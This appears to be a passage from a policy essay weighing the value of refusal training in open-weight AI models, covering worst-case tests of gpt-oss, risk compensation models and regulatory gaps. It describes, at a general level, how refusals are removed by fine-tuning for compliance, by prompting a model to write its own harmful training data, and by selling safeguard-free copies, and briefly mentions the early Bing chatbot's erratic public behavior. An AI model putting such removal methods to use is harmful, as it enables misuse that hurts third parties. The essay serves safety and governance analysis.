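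The argument against giving refusals much weight is that the people who do the worst damage have the time, money or skill to remove them, and that removal barely reduces the model's performance. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The model soon refused almost nothing and did about as well as before on tests of general ability. Attackers don't even have to collect harmful examples to train on, because they can prompt the refusing model to write them, as Tse and colleagues note.

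Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources like those of an AI company. They argue that the links between these groups matter more than any one group, because a professional team can remove a model's refusals and publish the result for ordinary users to run. In the example, this is why the share of casual misusers stopped by refusals falls from 60 to 15 percent.

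Both arguments can be right, because refusals can be worth training even if they do little to prevent the gravest harms. The case for refusal training is strongest for self-harm and image abuse, where people often act on impulse and a casual attempt can do serious damage. It is weakest for biological weapons and skilled hacking, where the most dangerous people are the least likely to give up.

However, someone can spend weeks getting round refusals and still lack the skill to build anything, and a skilled person with only a passing interest might give up at once. If many of the most capable people are only mildly tempted, refusals prevent more harm than the example suggests. There is no good evidence on how common such people are.

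### Could refusals lead to more dangerous releases?

A safeguard that does a little good could still do harm overall if developers or regulators overestimate it. Child-resistant caps raised the same concern, since some parents may have trusted the caps and left bottles within reach.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, give one of the fullest published versions of this argument. They discuss alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, including getting models to refuse misuse. One of their worries is a "false sense of security". Company leaders or regulators might believe a model's safeguards are good enough and allow a release they would otherwise have stopped. They might also conclude that AI in general is safe because current models behave well, even if the same techniques won't work on more capable models.

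Guest and colleagues give the example of the early Bing chatbot, whose strange public behavior made the news. They think Microsoft could have prevented much of this with existing techniques, but that it may have been better for the world that it didn't. The failure did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. By the same reasoning, a model that refuses a journalist's test questions may leave the impression that nobody can misuse it.

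Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", which can arise even when everyone judges the risks correctly. A developer won't release a model that is likely to cause a disaster, because the disaster would hurt the developer too. If safety work makes the model somewhat safer, releasing it may become profitable for the developer even though the expected harm to everyone else, who bear most of the risk, still outweighs the benefit to them. Better information would correct a false sense of security, but it wouldn't remove this incentive. To address the incentive problem, Guest and colleagues suggest measures such as licences that let a regulator block a release, and strong security around the weights of the riskiest models, so that fewer people can decide to deploy them.

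Economists call this kind of response risk compensation, and the classic example is a driver who goes faster because the car is safer. Phil Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a simple model to show how large the effect could be. His example is a catastrophe that AI itself causes, but the logic would also apply to misuse.

In the model, outsiders first do an amount of safety work S, and a lab then chooses how capable a system to release, C. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls as the system becomes more capable and rises with safety work. A catastrophe is worth zero to the lab, and avoiding one is worth C + k, where k is the value the lab puts on a world that survives without AI. The lab therefore maximises:

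e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The best choice is C = S − k, or no release if k is larger than S. If k is zero, the lab responds to twice as much safety work by releasing a system twice as capable, and the probability of avoiding a catastrophe stays at about 37 percent.

If k is above zero, which Trammell considers more typical, safety work can make a catastrophe more likely. It lowers the risk of each additional unit of capability, so the lab adds more units. With k = 1, raising safety work (S) from 2 to 4 leads the lab to raise capability (C) from 1 to 3, and the probability of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 61 to 47 percent.

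These figures depend on the formula, and Trammell says he doesn't know whether the effect is large for AI. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, another forum post, adds that competition between developers often makes risk compensation worse. It draws on Robert Trager and colleagues' model of the trade-off between safety and performance.

A commenter replied to Trammell that AI labs were hardly holding back. If a developer would release its most capable model anyway, adding refusals can't lead it to release a more dangerous one, so any harm they prevent is a gain. Trammell mostly agreed, but expected labs to hold back more as their systems became more dangerous, in which case risk compensation could have a larger effect.

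That reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Anthropic has since withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Developers that withhold models or remove training material for safety reasons could also do so less if they trusted their models' refusals.

The two-group example gives a rough idea of how much trust would be too much. Refusals that prevent 23 percent of the harm are worth having unless they lead the developer to release a model that, without them, would do at least 29 percent more harm. If refusals prevent only 5 percent, releasing a model that would do about 5 percent more harm without them cancels the benefit.

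Suppose the developer trusts the refusals and therefore releases a model that is 20 percent more harmful. At first, harm is 7 percent lower than it would have been with the less harmful model and no refusals. After copies without the refusals become easy to use, it is 14 percent higher. Guest and colleagues advise developers to keep the ability to restrict or withdraw a model in case they have misjudged it, for instance by offering access only through their own servers, but developers lose that ability once they publish the weights.

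It is hard to tell whether such misplaced trust has already led to a release, because we can't see what a developer would have done without refusals. But some developers have treated refusals as evidence of safety. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI observed that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. They considered this method useful but flawed, because it tests only the released version and not what an attacker could turn it into.

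Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing. After removing the model's refusals, OpenAI trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges.

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. On one biology test, the version of gpt-oss intended for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version did better than human experts. On most of the other tests, the modified versions scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. In biology, they were at most slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

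Removing a model's refusals before measuring its risk is a good answer to the worry about false reassurance, because the refusals then can't make the model look safer than it is. Tse and colleagues recommend the same approach. Under their framework, a developer should publish the weights without restrictions only if the risk is acceptable even for versions with the refusals removed and versions fine-tuned maliciously. They also set a lower threshold for counting a capability as dangerous in open-weight models than in closed ones.

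GLM-5.3 shows how hard that standard is to meet. Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of a careful release because Z.ai gave vetted security partners access first and published the weights last. About a month after the release, a startup was selling a version with the safeguards removed. The early access may have given defenders time to prepare, but by the framework's own standard, Z.ai should have assessed the model without its safeguards.

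A worst-case test still needs a baseline for comparison. Wallace and colleagues gave weight to how much risk gpt-oss would add to that from models already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable on its own. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add to that from closed ones, so developers lack a reliable baseline for these comparisons.

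Not every developer has to run such tests. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, developers decide whether to release an open-weight model entirely on their own judgement, without shared standards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI policy, found that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries. The developers that test least are probably also the most likely to be reassured by a high refusal rate.

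Refusal training can't reassure regulators into approving a release that they don't review. A voluntary US framework introduced in August 2026 asks major developers to have new models checked before release, but it doesn't cover open models, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The Tech Policy Press article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that the government should include them, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reduce a company's duty to limit the risks. If regulators begin to review open-weight models, it will matter a great deal whether they test them with the refusals intact.

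Regulators could also make the opposite mistake and block useful models because their refusals are easy to remove. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that a fixation on safeguards inside the model has led to proposals that would discourage open releases. On this view, refusals are one protection among many, since banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix weaknesses, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. This argument is reasonable for fraud and for many physical weapons, because the misuser needs a payment or a material that somebody else controls. It is less convincing for a fake sexual image, which one person can make at home and send directly to the victim.
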